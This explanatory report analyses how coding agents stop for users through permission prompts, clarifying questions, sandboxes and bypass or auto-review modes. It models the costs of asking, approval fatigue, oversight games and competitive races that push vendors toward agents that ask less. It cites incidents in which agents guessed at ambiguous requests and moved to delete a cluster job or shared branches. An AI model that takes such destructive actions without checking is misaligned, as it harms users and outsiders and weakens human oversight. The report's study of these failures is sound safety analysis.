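# Market pressure toward AI agents that run without interrupting their users

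## The ways an agent stops for its user

An AI agent is a language model that acts as well as writes. A program gives the model tools, such as a command line, a file editor or a web browser, and the model uses them one after another until it judges the task finished. Researchers have not agreed on an exact definition. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models, defines an agent as an AI system with tools that allow it to take actions. The study describes this as compatible with the programmer Simon Willison's shorter definition, a system that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool use recorded through Anthropic's interface for developers, so a coding task is a fair example of what agents do.

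Agents often stop before the end of a task because the product requires the user's permission, the model has a question, or the user has seen something wrong. Afterward, someone may still have to check the work. Different parties cause these stops, though people tend to call all of this "human in the loop". Pressure on agents to run without interruption can remove one kind of stop while leaving another in place.

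### One task from start to finish

Suppose a programmer at a small online shop asks a coding agent to add a feature that lets customers save their past orders. The model receives this instruction and a description of its tools. It responds with a tool call, a structured request to run one tool on one input, such as a request to open the file that handles checkout. The surrounding program runs the call and returns the result to the model, which then issues the next call. The agent rarely needs approval to read files in the project.

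The agent now finds that the shop has no database. It can pick one or ask the user. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the model asks through a tool call. It writes one to four questions with two to four options each, according to Anthropic's developer guide, which also uses the choice of database as an example. Work pauses until the user answers, and the pause can last indefinitely.

If the programmer has chosen plan mode, the agent also stops after exploring the project and writing a plan. Claude Code normally blocks edits until the programmer approves the plan.

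The agent then starts editing. Under the strictest ordinary setting, the program holds each edit and shows it to the programmer, who allows or refuses it. A refusal goes back to the model, which may try another way. The same process applies before the agent runs the command that creates the database tables and before it downloads a software package from the internet.

Halfway through, the programmer notices that the agent is storing prices without their currency, and stops it to say so. The agent corrects this, runs the tests and reports that it has finished. The programmer reads the diff, a line-by-line comparison of the old code with the new. In a team, the change usually becomes a pull request, a proposal that people review before merging it into the project.

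### Who causes the stop

A **permission prompt** is a stop that the product imposes so that the user can allow or refuse one action before it runs. A rule about kinds of action triggers the prompt, and the model cannot waive that rule. Anthropic's documentation states that Claude Code, not the model, enforces permission rules. Written instructions can change what the model attempts but not what the product allows.

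**Help-seeking** is an agent's choice to stop and ask a person for information, a decision or approval. A **clarifying question** is the narrower case in which the agent asks because the task is unclear or incomplete. For its autonomy study, Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons Claude Code stopped itself in a sample of 500,000 completed turns (a turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops). The most common reason, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. Another 21% of these stops were to gather diagnostic information or test results, 13% were to clarify a vague or incomplete request, and 12% were to ask for missing credentials or access.

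Another 11% of the stops were requests for approval before an action. These requests came from the model rather than from the product's permission prompts, though the two look much the same on the user's screen. Turning off the product's prompts would not by itself remove these requests, but changing the model's training could.

In an interruption, the user stops the agent. In the same study, users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). The next most common reason was that the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Users can interrupt only if they are watching the agent or at least checking on it from time to time.

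In a review, the user checks the agent's work after it is done. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the manual for its coding agent Codex, advises users to treat the agent's suggestions like any other pull request, by running targeted checks and reading the diffs. This is good protection against mistakes in changes that are still proposals, but it does little about commands the agent has already run, such as one that deleted a database.

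### Prompts without questions, and questions without prompts

VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, provides the clearest example of an agent that can stop asking for security approval but still ask its user questions. Visual Studio Magazine (2026) tried the agent in March under several settings. With Bypass Approvals, the security dialogs disappeared, but the agent still stopped for the user when something was ambiguous. With Autopilot, the questions were answered automatically too. Microsoft's *Your first agent session* makes the same distinction, explaining that bypassing approvals removes the security prompts but keeps the user available for judgment calls. Microsoft has since renamed and rearranged these settings, but Autopilot still automatically answers questions that would otherwise hold up the work.

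Similarly, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code never auto-approves its question tool, even in its most permissive mode, which skips permission prompts. In an interactive session, an agent that can edit files and run almost any command without asking may still stop to find out which of two designs the user prefers.

The reverse case, in which an agent asks for permission but not for clarification, is less obvious and probably more dangerous. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* includes an example adapted from the company's internal log of incidents. A user told an agent "cancel my job", and the agent queried the computing cluster, picked the job with the closest name and tried to delete it. If every permission prompt had been switched on, the user would have seen a delete command, a job identifier and a choice between allowing and refusing. They would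 have caught a wrong match if they knew their job's identifier, but otherwise they might well have approved it. The agent needed to ask which job the user meant, and permission prompts don't include that question.

In a similar example from the log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent moved to delete branches (parallel versions of the code) on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. An approval prompt checks the action the agent has chosen but not the interpretation of the request that led to it.

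Some settings affect both kinds of stop. Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a separate AI model that approves or refuses actions. According to Anthropic's November 2026 documentation, the mode also discourages the agent from stopping to ask clarifying questions, unless the user's instruction explicitly depends on its asking. A user who turns it on only to avoid permission prompts therefore gets fewer questions too.

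Reviewing an agent's work is separate from these stops. A user can approve forty commands one at a time and never read the resulting diff. Claude Code also has a setting that lets file edits run without a prompt, for users who review them afterwards.

### The settings in current coding agents

UT Austin's lecture slides, *Permissions and sandboxing*, reduce every permission system to what the agent can touch and when it has to ask. A **sandbox** is a technical boundary that limits which files, networks and systems the agent can touch. On a user's own machine, the operating system typically enforces it. The other settings control when the agent has to ask. **Auto-approve** means any setting that lets actions run without the user approving each one. One form is the **allow rule**, a saved rule that lets every command of a given kind run without a prompt. The most permissive form, **bypass mode**,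 removes permission prompts without replacing them with another check.

The main products have converged on much the same range of ways to stop for the user. This range appears in Anthropic's and OpenAI's manuals, Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions*, and *Run Modes*, which covers the code editor Cursor.

| Setting | What happens before an action runs | Why a user might want it | Examples |
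|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | The user answers a prompt for most edits, commands and network requests | The work is sensitive or the code unfamiliar | Manual in Claude Code |
| Sandbox | Nothing, while the action stays inside the boundary; leaving it needs approval | A mistake can damage only what lies inside | Codex's usual setting; available in the other three |
| Allow rules | Matching commands run at once; others go through the usual checks | The same harmless command, such as running the tests, keeps prompting | Allowlist in Cursor; saved command prefixes in VS Code |
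| Automated reviewer | A second AI model approves or refuses the riskier actions | The task is long and the user wants some check without answering prompts | Auto mode in Claude Code; Assisted permissions in VS Code; Auto-review in Cursor and Codex |
| Bypass mode | Nothing | The agent runs in a disposable container or virtual machine | Allow all in VS Code; Run Everything in Cursor; Full Access in Codex |

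A sandbox can be combined with most of the other four, so the five don't form a single scale. In VS Code, an enabled sandbox still restricts terminal commands when the user has selected Allow all, although it doesn't cover every tool. Codex lets a user turn off approval prompts with any level of sandbox. In one combination that OpenAI suggests for automated pipelines, the agent never asks for approval and can only read files.

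An agent that never prompts its user may therefore have either broad or narrow permissions. Claude Code's dontAsk mode, meant for pipelines and locked-down environments, blocks every action that would normally prompt the user, as well as the agent's question tool. The session never waits for anyone, but unlike in bypass mode, the agent can do only what someone approved in advance.

Even in bypass mode, Claude Code normally stops for approval before running a command it recognizes as one that would delete the user's home directory. In the terminal, if the user doesn't respond within two minutes, the program blocks the command and the agent continues with other work.

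### Whose autonomy it is

Discussions of AI often treat autonomy as something a model has more or less of, which is right in one sense. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. This estimate measures capability in an idealized setting where nobody interrupts and nothing has real consequences.

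In actual use, the median Claude Code turn lasted about 45 seconds in the months around the start of 2026, and only one turn in a thousand ran longer than roughly 42 minutes. Anthropic points out that these figures aren't directly comparable with METR's five hours, because METR's figure is the time a person would need, while the 42 minutes is how long the agent ran. Still, in practice the agent paused to ask questions and users interrupted it, and METR's test includes neither.

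Anthropic's researchers concluded that autonomy in practice is "co-constructed by the model, the user, and the product". Part of their evidence is that the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The rise was smooth, without the jumps at each model release that one would expect if capability alone were responsible. This evidence is only suggestive, because the number of users was growing fast, people may have been attempting harder tasks, and the researchers could not separate these influences. The figure fell somewhat after mid-January, and one of their tentative explanations is that the user base had doubled and brought in different people with different work.

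An agent's requests for clarification also have more than one cause. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, which presumably explains part of the difference. But the researchers warn that product features such as plan mode may also have affected the count, and that Claude may not have been stopping at the right moments.

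*Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, by Stein, Cihon and colleagues, measures the product's share directly, without assessing the model's behavior. It scores the orchestration code, the program that runs the model and connects it to its tools, for the impact it permits and the oversight it provides. The paper demonstrates the method on AutoGen, a framework for building agents, and on selected applications. Inspecting the code shows whether an approval step exists, but it can't establish whether users read what they approve.

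The same model can therefore ask questions in one product but not in another. If a developer gives Claude a restricted list of tools that omits the question tool, the agent cannot ask the user clarifying questions, however it was trained. Subagents, which a main agent starts to handle parts of a job, never have the tool. Under VS Code's Autopilot, an agent may ask a question and receive an automatic answer without the user deciding anything. In all three cases, a log of the questions that users answered would be empty, just as it would be if the model had never learned to ask.

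## When an interruption is worth its cost

An agent that never stops for its user may be acting sensibly, because every stop takes some of the user's attention and may delay the work, and most of the actions an agent proposes are harmless. A stop is worthwhile when the user's answer would improve the next decision enough to justify the attention and delay. Decision theory calls this the value of information, an idea that *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), which examines when agents should ask for clarification, traces to work from 1956 and 1966.

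### The price of one prompt

Let p be the chance that an action is harmful and L the loss if it runs. Without a permission prompt, the expected loss is p × L. With one, the user catches a harmful action with probability d, so the expected loss falls to p × L × (1 − d), but the user pays c, the cost of attention and waiting. Asking pays when the saving is larger than the cost:

p × L × d > c

(This ignores the times when a user refuses a harmless action, which make asking slightly more expensive.)

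Suppose the agent at the small online shop wants to run a command on the customer database. The command has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being harmful, and repairing the damage would cost the programmer $2,000, so the expected loss is $2.00. Reading the prompt takes 20 seconds, which costs $0.50 at $90 an hour. If the programmer reads carefully enough to catch 80% of harmful commands, the prompt saves $1.60 on average, over three times its cost.

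Real users may be much less careful. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which paid testers caught a planted dangerous command only 13.6% of the time. With d at 0.136, the same prompt is worth $0.27 and costs $0.50, so the programmer is better off without it. To break even, the programmer would have to catch one harmful command in four.

A low d can result from the prompt rather than the reader. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of agents damaging files, links 31 of them to prompts that gave the user too little information to decide. The prompts displayed the command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets any code inside the script run.

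A clarifying question helps when the answer changes what the agent does. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows how to calculate this benefit. The agent assigns a probability to each thing the user might want and finds the best action given those probabilities. It then works out how much better it could do by choosing its action after hearing each possible answer. The average improvement is the value of the question, and the agent asks the question if that value is greater than c. If every possible answer would lead to the same action, the question has no value, however unsure the agent is.

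The value of a question also depends on what the agent would do without asking. If an agent told to "clean up old branches" would delete only the copies on the user's machine, a wrong guess means the user has to ask again. With a 30% chance of a wrong guess and $2 of lost time, the question is worth $0.60, barely more than the cost of answering it. If the agent would delete branches on the shared server, the question is worth far more.

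### Losses that fall on other people

Now suppose the harmful command would also cost the shop's customers $8,000, bringing the total loss to $10,000. Even with the inattentive reader, the prompt is worth $1.36 to society. The programmer's share of that is still $0.27, so they still gain by not asking.

| Reader | Losses counted | Value of the prompt | After the $0.50 cost | Asking pays if the chance of harm is above |
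|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful (d = 0.8) | User's $2,000 | $1.60 | +$1.10 | 1 in 3,200 |
| Inattentive (d = 0.136) | User's $2,000 | $0.27 | −$0.23 | 1 in 544 |
| Careful (d = 0.8) | Everyone's $10,000 | $8.00 | +$7.50 | 1 in 16,000 |
| Inattentive (d = 0.136) | Everyone's $10,000 | $1.36 | +$0.86 | 1 in 2,720 |

The last column gives the private and social thresholds. If the user is an inattentive reader, and the chance of harm is between 1 in 2,720 and 1 in 544, society would want the agent to ask before acting but the user would not. The user counts only their own losses, so better information about the risk wouldn't change their choice. Having to pay for the customers' losses would, which is the usual argument for liability.

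Herley made a similar argument about computer security in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009). Users ignore much of the security advice they receive, and Herley argues that this is economically rational because following it takes more effort than it saves. If users spent even a minute a day reading web addresses to avoid phishing, their time would be worth about a hundred times as much as all phishing losses.

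Self-interest leads users to want too few prompts when other people bear the losses, but it can also lead a cautious software maker to add too many. According to *The security cost of cheap user interaction*, each false alarm or unnecessary interaction leaves less attention for everything else that needs it. A software maker who adds a prompt bears neither the user's lost time nor the consequences when the user then skims a warning from another program.

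### What waiting costs

The $0.50 figure applies if the user is at the keyboard and loses only 20 seconds. Someone who has turned to other work also needs time to get back into that work afterward. If that takes the programmer five minutes, c rises to $8.00, and even the careful reader's prompt is no longer worth its cost.

An interruption costs even more at night. Suppose the agent stops for approval at 11 p.m. and the programmer wakes up at 7 a.m. If each hour's delay to the finished feature costs the shop $5, the eight idle hours add $40, and c rises to $40.50. With a careful reader, asking is then worth the cost only if the action has at least about a 1 in 40 chance of being harmful, up from 1 in 3,200.

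The full eight hours count only if the agent had at least eight hours of work left. If it had three hours left, it would have finished at 2 a.m., but the programmer wouldn't have been there to use the feature until 7 a.m. Waiting for approval means the programmer gets it at 10 a.m. instead, a delay of three hours, so c is $15.50.

An agent can also keep working while it waits for an answer. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model several agents that share one person, who is available only some of the time. Each agent is missing one piece of information. It can search existing records for it, ask the person, or carry on with work that doesn't depend on the answer. The model has separate costs for notifying the person, for their time answering, and for each period of delay. In the overnight example, if six hours of the work don't depend on the answer, the agent idles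 for two hours instead of eight, and c falls from $40.50 to $10.50. If none of the eight hours depend on the answer, c returns to $0.50.

Wang and colleagues show that an agent with other work to do can be better off asking sooner, because the person can reply while it works. In one of their numerical cases, the person is available half the time, and there is an even chance that the missing information is in the records. An agent with nothing else to do should search the records first, and it ends up needing the person half the time. An agent with one unit of other work should ask at once and keep working if the person is available. If not, it should search, and it can withdraw the question if it finds the answer first. The person then answers 75% of the time.

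Without the option to withdraw, the agent with work to do would also search first, and total cost would be slightly higher (3.60 rather than 3.55 in the model's units). So the better design in this case asks the person more. Wang and colleagues conclude that people shouldn't judge agents or interfaces only by how rarely they ask.

When several agents share one person, each answer also keeps the other agents waiting. If two agents both need an answer before they can continue, and the person is available half the time, the agent answered second waits two extra periods on average. Wang and colleagues prove that no priority score based on each task alone can always pick the right question to answer first. An urgent question should sometimes wait if the agent that asked it is likely to find the answer itself.

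### A reviewer who tires

So far d has been held constant, but in practice it probably falls as a user sees more prompts, a decline known as **approval fatigue**. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity have identified approval fatigue as a core vulnerability of approving actions one at a time.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models what follows from this decline. The idea of a tiring reviewer comes from FALCON, a system by Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, in which a human expert first warms up, then tires, and recovers overnight. Turan uses a simpler curve. After ℓ prompts, the reviewer catches a dangerous action with probability

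r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

C is the reviewer's capacity. If C is 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 prompts, half after 50 prompts, and one in five from the 65th prompt on.

Turan applied this curve to 125 coding actions, chosen to include many hard cases, and labeled 83 of them as dangerous enough to need approval or blocking. A language model gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions above a threshold went to the simulated reviewer, and the rest ran immediately. A dangerous action could get through either because the model scored it too low or because the tired reviewer approved it. Lowering the threshold reduces the first kind of error but increases the second.

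Sending every action to a reviewer with a capacity of 25 let 57% of the dangerous ones through. The best threshold sent 64% of actions and cut that to 42%. With a capacity of 50, sending 72% of actions worked best, letting through 22% of the dangerous ones, compared with 39% when every action was sent. Even with a capacity of 10, sending 64% of actions worked best, though 56% of the dangerous ones still got through.

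Each prompt also has a cost because it makes the reviewer slightly worse at reviewing all the later ones. Suppose that in the shop example, the programmer's d has dropped to 0.7 and is falling by 0.02 with each prompt. If 20 more prompts are coming, each about an action with an expected loss of $2, one extra prompt now causes 20 × 0.02 × $2 = $0.80 of additional missed harm. This raises the extra prompt's full cost from $0.50 to $1.30, and it is worth only $1.40.

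Turan says the result follows from the assumed curve and isn't a finding about real people. The result also requires a scoring model that can tell safe actions from dangerous ones at least some of the time. If the scores were random, sending everything to the simulated reviewer would be best, because its catch rate never drops below one in five and each further prompt would therefore add to the expected number of catches. Fewer prompts make the system safer only if the ones removed are mostly about harmless actions.

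In Anthropic's experiment, testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Readers do seem to get worse as prompts accumulate, as the curve shows, but these testers started at a lower catch rate than the curve does. Even at d = 0.17, the example prompt is worth $0.34, which is less than it costs, so reducing the number of prompts would not by itself have made the remaining ones worth answering.

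### A game between agent and overseer

Turan's reviewer looks at whatever arrives. In a real product, the user also decides how closely to watch, possibly before knowing what the agent will do. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models this choice alongside the agent's. At each step, a policy that stays fixed after training proposes an action. The agent chooses to play (run the action) or ask, while the human simultaneously chooses to trust or oversee. The proposed action runs unchanged unless the agent asks and the human oversees, in which case the human can replace it or shut the system down. If the agent plays, the human can't stop the action, so safety depends entirely on whether the agent asks.

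Their main theorem concerns an agent that switches from asking to playing at one point in a task. If the switch leaves the agent at least as well off by its own measure, then it can't leave the human worse off. This holds under two conditions:

- **The game is a Markov potential game.** There is a single function, the potential, that tracks both players' incentives. Whenever one player changes their own behavior, that player's expected reward changes by exactly as much as the potential does.
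- **Being asked is a burden.** Apart from what the potential already includes, the human gains nothing from being asked more often.

The agent's gain from the switch equals the rise in the potential. The human's gain equals the same rise plus a remainder, and the burden condition ensures the remainder is not negative.

The easiest way to satisfy both conditions is to give the agent and the human the same reward, with a penalty for unsafe actions and a small penalty for each request and each act of oversight. The guarantee is then almost true by definition, since whatever is better for one is better for the other. A second theorem is more useful here. If some pair of strategies avoids all unsafe actions, then the safe pair with the least oversight is stable, meaning that neither player can reduce oversight by changing their own behavior without risking an unsafe action.

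Overman and Bayati treat these conditions as specifications for a designer to meet, and also work out what happens if the rewards differ a little. If each player's reward differs from a shared one by at most κ per step, an agent's self-interested switch to playing can reduce the human's total reward by at most 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight on each future step relative to the one before. With γ = 0.99, that is 400κ. If training gave an agent a private bonus of one cent for every step without an interruption, the guarantee would allow a loss of up to $4 per switch, eight times the cost of the prompt at the shop. This is a worst case, but it means that a small bias toward not asking can remove most of the protection. The game also has only two players, so an agent and its user can share the same reward and still leave the shop's customers with an $8,000 loss.

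One test scenario shows why an agent does badly if it always asks or never asks. A user is hosting a party from 8 p.m. and tells an agent to give smart-lock access to everyone invited by email. The agent has an 80% chance of misreading the guest list and a 75% chance of leaving access open too long, because the user gave no end time. Each mistake subtracts 40, completing the task adds 30, and each supervised step subtracts 6. Never asking yields 30 − 32 − 30 = −32. Asking at every step, including harmless ones such as searching the inbox, yields about −18. Overman and Bayati give a figure of about +21 for asking only at the two risky steps. Counting supervision penalties and early halts as they do for the always-ask strategy brings it closer to +11, which is still easily the best of the three.

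They then trained two copies of a 30-billion-parameter language model, one as the agent and one as the human, on 114 scenarios of this kind and tested them on 30 others. The agent learned to ask at over 99% of the risky points and about 4% of the safe ones. This is encouraging evidence that a model can learn to ask selectively when the reward penalizes asking. But the simulated human didn't tire, and oversight always prevented the violation in these scenarios. That amounts to d = 1, the assumption that the experiment with paid testers most clearly contradicts.

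### When nobody knows p or L

The formula is more useful as a guide than as a calculator, because nobody can look up the chance that a given command is harmful or what the harm would cost. A designer needs to know only whether p × L is above c/d, which is $3.68 for the inattentive reader and $0.63 for the careful one. The expected loss from running tests in a disposable container is well below either figure. If deleting the live customer database would cost $100,000, even a 1 in 1,000 chance that the user didn't want it deleted gives an expected loss of $100. A wrong choice costs little when p × L is close to the threshold, so the expensive errors come from estimates that are off by a factor of ten or more.

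Visible features of an action can provide rough estimates of the unknowns. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests considering whether the action is reversible, whether it affects other people or outside systems, what it costs, how confident the agent is about the user's intent, and whether the agent has done the same thing before. The first three mostly help estimate L, and the other two help estimate p. In its analysis of sessions, Anthropic graded harm from 0 (overwriting a scratch file) to 10 (leaking a company's entire source code), with deleting rows from a production database at 7.

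A language model can also estimate the quantities itself, but the evidence for this is mixed. Dong and colleagues had models state their own probabilities and simulate the user's possible answers. Across guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping, this matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, adapted the method for customer-service tasks with simulated users and found that it didn't save attention. They applied an attention penalty for each question and increased it if the question was hard to read or avoidable. On a 100-point scale, the penalty was 30.7 with the method and 29.5 when agents could ask freely. A simple cap of one to three questions cut it to 13.7, but the task score fell from 49.4 to 44.7. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how much a user values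 their attention.

People may disagree about the risk of the same action. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions while playing three different reviewers. The pragmatic one called 87 of them safe and the cautious one only 45. Agreement among the three was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. These reviewers were simulated, but real ones presumably also differ in how much risk they accept, and a better estimate of p would not resolve that difference.

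Every permission setting implies some view of p and L, even if the user doesn't know either value. Someone who turns on bypass mode is acting as if no remaining prompt were worth its cost. Their own experience is a poor check on that assumption. If 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, a user who has answered 200 prompts has an 82% chance of never having seen a harmful one, and will have spent $100 of their time answering. They may also never learn of losses that fall on other people.

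## What it would mean for the market to select against asking

A vendor builds one product for many users. If most of them undervalue the same questions, the product may stop asking those questions altogether. The argument that the market selects against asking has five premises:

1. Products differ in how often they stop to ask the user.
2. Buyers notice the cost of a question at once but rarely see the harm it averted.
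3. Products that ask less therefore sell better.
4. Vendors copy what sells and train their models for it.
5. Nothing corrects the result when it goes too far.

Like natural selection, this process needs variation (premise 1), unequal success (premise 3) and inheritance (premise 4). Nobody has to intend the result. A vendor could want its agent to ask at the right times and still remove questions, release after release, because users complain about them. Premise 2 explains why the wrong products would succeed. Without premise 5, agents might ask too little for a while, but the losses would eventually lead vendors to make them ask more.

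"Asking" here covers both the product's permission prompts and the agent's own questions. The premises could hold for one and fail for the other.

### When asking less is a problem

An agent that asks half as many questions as last year's version may be more competent and no longer need the answers. A sandbox or an automated reviewer may now do the job that the user's answers used to do. Or the agent may be going ahead when it should ask. The count of questions is the same in each case. A missing question can be evidence of selection against help-seeking only if it was warranted, meaning worth the interruption when losses to everyone affected are counted. Even then, the cause might be something else, such as a model that is bad at noticing ambiguity.

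An experimenter could test why an agent asks fewer questions by running the same tasks with the questions restored. If the agent has become more competent, the results will barely change. If another check has replaced the user, the results will change noticeably only when the experimenter also switches off that check. If the questions were warranted, restoring them will prevent more harm than the interruptions cause.

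Some cases are harder to classify. Suppose an agent used to misread "clean up old branches" 30% of the time and now misreads it 3% of the time. If a wrong guess wastes $2, the expected loss has fallen from $0.60 to $0.06, so a question that costs $0.50 is no longer worth asking. If a wrong guess would destroy $500 of colleagues' work, the expected loss has fallen from $150 to $15, and the agent should still ask. An agent that stops asking in both cases has become more competent, but it now skips a question it should ask. Greater competence makes errors rarer without reducing the damage each one does, and people tend to give more competent agents more important work.

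In the "cancel my job" incident from Anthropic's log, an automated reviewer could recognize that deleting a job is risky, but it couldn't know which job the user meant unless the conversation contained that information. So if a vendor introduces a reviewer and discourages clarifying questions in the same release, the reviewer may be a good substitute for permission prompts but a poor one for the questions.

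Some prompts go unread. For the inattentive programmer at the online shop, the prompt was more trouble than it was worth, so removing it would be an improvement if nobody else stood to lose anything. But a clearer prompt might have been worth the programmer's time. If the vendor removes the prompt because that is easier to build and sells just as well, users lose a question that would have been worth asking in a better form. The fair comparison is with the best prompt the vendor could reasonably have built, but there is no data on a prompt that was never built.

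### Quality that buyers cannot see

In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), the economist George Akerlof explained how bad products can drive out good ones when only the seller knows which is which. In his main example, used cars range evenly in quality from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times that, so every car ought to be sold. But at any price p up to 2, owners offer only the cars worth less than p to them. The average car on sale then has quality p/2 and is worth only three quarters of p to a buyer, so nobody buys at any price.

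If buyers judge a product by the market average, most of the return on good quality goes to sellers as a group rather than to the one who provided it. Ross Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* uses this reasoning to explain why bad security products tend to displace good ones.

Agents differ from used cars because buyers can see part of their quality. Suppose one agent asks ten questions a day, each costing the user $0.50 to answer, and thereby prevents an $8,000 loss once every 1,000 working days. The questions cost $5 a day and save $8 on average. A rival agent never asks. After 100 days, the first agent's user has spent $500 on answering, while the rival's user has a 90% chance of having lost nothing, in which case the worse agent looks $500 better. The vendor of the better agent loses sales because of its quality, whereas Akerlof's honest seller only goes unrewarded for it.

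Akerlof's argument also requires the seller to know more than the buyer. If both have the same estimate of each car's quality, trade recovers. Vendors of agents probably know more than buyers, since they can study failures across many sessions. But vendors may not know which questions prevented harm either, because a prevented loss leaves little trace in the logs. Both sides would then rely on the number of interruptions, which they can count.

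Premise 2 is more plausible for permission prompts than for clarifying questions. A user who approves the two-hundredth harmless command learns nothing about the prompt's value, but answering a clarifying question with "no, only the branches on my machine" immediately shows the user that the agent was about to get it wrong.

### Losses that fall on outsiders

Better information would not help if someone other than the buyer bears the loss. Anderson cites the economist Hal Varian's point that people might happily spend $100 on software to protect their own computers, but hardly $1 to stop attackers from using those computers against Amazon or Microsoft. The online shop's customers are in Amazon's position, because they suffer if the shop's agent leaks their data but didn't choose the agent or its settings.

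Fraud at cash machines shows how much it can matter who bears the losses. In the United States, when a customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Anderson reports that banks in those three countries grew careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks had much less fraud even though they spent less on security. This only partly supports premise 5. The carelessness lasted while others paid for it, but it ended when the fraud became severe enough, and a different rule about who pays had prevented it in the United States.

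### Races that the less careful firm wins

Competition can also make a firm careless about risks it understands and would bear itself. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) study a game in which two firms repeatedly choose between safe and unsafe development. For this report, safe development can stand for building an agent that asks whenever asking is warranted, and unsafe development for building one that skips those questions.

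A careful firm advances one step per round and a careless one advances 1.5. In each round, the firms divide a market worth 4 in proportion to their speed, and care costs 1. The race lasts nine rounds on average, and the firm ahead at the end wins 100, or each wins 50 if they tie. A winner that was careless throughout then has a probability p of a setback that wipes out all its earnings, a risk the loser doesn't face.

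| Choices | Firm's payoff per round | Expected payoff for the whole race |
|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 1 | 59 |
| Firm careful, rival careless | 0.6 | 5.4 |
| Firm careless, rival careful | 2.4 | 121.6 × (1 − p) |
| Both careless | 2 | 68 × (1 − p) |

Carelessness always pays better within a round, so only the risk of a setback can make care worthwhile. For firms that stick to one approach throughout, the outcome depends on p:

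- **Below 13%**, both firms do better if both are careless.
- **From 13% to 51%**, both would do better if both were careful, but carelessness pays more whatever the rival does. This is the trap that people usually mean by a race to the bottom.
- **From 52% to 92%**, each firm's best choice is to match its rival, so both being careful and both being careless are stable.
- **Above 92%**, care is the better choice whatever the rival does.

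The game assumes that the firm taking a risk bears all of it, but the trap is larger when outsiders bear some of it. Suppose carelessness has a 60% chance of causing a serious failure, but the vendor loses its earnings in only a quarter of those cases because users and outsiders absorb the rest. The vendor then acts as if p were 15%. Against a careful rival, a careless firm now expects about 103 instead of 49, while a careful firm expects 59. Mutual care is therefore no longer stable, although the total danger hasn't changed.

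Fernández Domingos and Han also had 338 people play the game online for small payments, with p at 10%, 60% or 90%. After the first round, players chose the unsafe option 64% of the time at the lowest risk and 56% at the other two. A planned comparison of the two higher levels found no difference. The clearest predictor of an unsafe choice was the rival's previous move. For players who were level in the race and had just played safe, the odds of switching to unsafe were nearly twice as high if the rival had just played unsafe. The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests, because the effect was statistically significant in only one of the two full analyses. The findings about rivals and falling behind came from exploratory analysis of people playing for a few pounds, so they show that people readily copy a careless rival but don't establish that companies do.

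Exposure could change the incentives. In *To regulate or not* by Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), customers may find out that a firm is careless, and the firm then earns nothing in that round. With the payoffs above, a firm earns less in a round by being careless than by being careful once the chance of exposure passes 58% against a careful rival, or 43% against a careless one. If premise 2 is right that buyers rarely learn which questions an agent should have asked, exposure will be far less likely than either figure.

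Han and colleagues found that exposure has much more effect in a long race, where firms live mainly on the income from each round, than in a short race for one huge prize. In long races with low risks, firms can even be more careful than is best for them collectively, if harm to outsiders is left out. Companies that sell agents by monthly subscription seem closer to the long race, unless they expect early leaders to keep their customers permanently. Anderson argued that software companies often do expect this, because switching is expensive and a product becomes more valuable as more people use it. This made it rational to "ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3". Agents probably don't lock in their customers to the same degree, since many programmers can try a rival agent on the same code within an hour.

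How much firms gain by cutting corners also depends on how similar their products are. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team's score is its capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, minus its level of safety, between 0 and 1. The highest score wins, and the winner avoids disaster with a probability equal to its safety level. If no team knows anyone's capability, each of n teams chooses a safety level of µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1, where e measures how much the teams dislike losing to each other. With µ and e both at 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. With two teams, e still at 1 and µ at 2 or more, the chance is zero, because capability decides the race and cutting safety gains too little. This suggests that an agent that stops asking questions will win few customers by doing so while one product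 is clearly better than the rest, and more as the products become more alike.

Extra rivals can also make care unprofitable. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of the game for up to five firms. The market doesn't grow as firms are added, and each careful firm still pays 1 for its care, so five careful firms would each lose 0.2 per round, while five careless ones would each earn 0.8.

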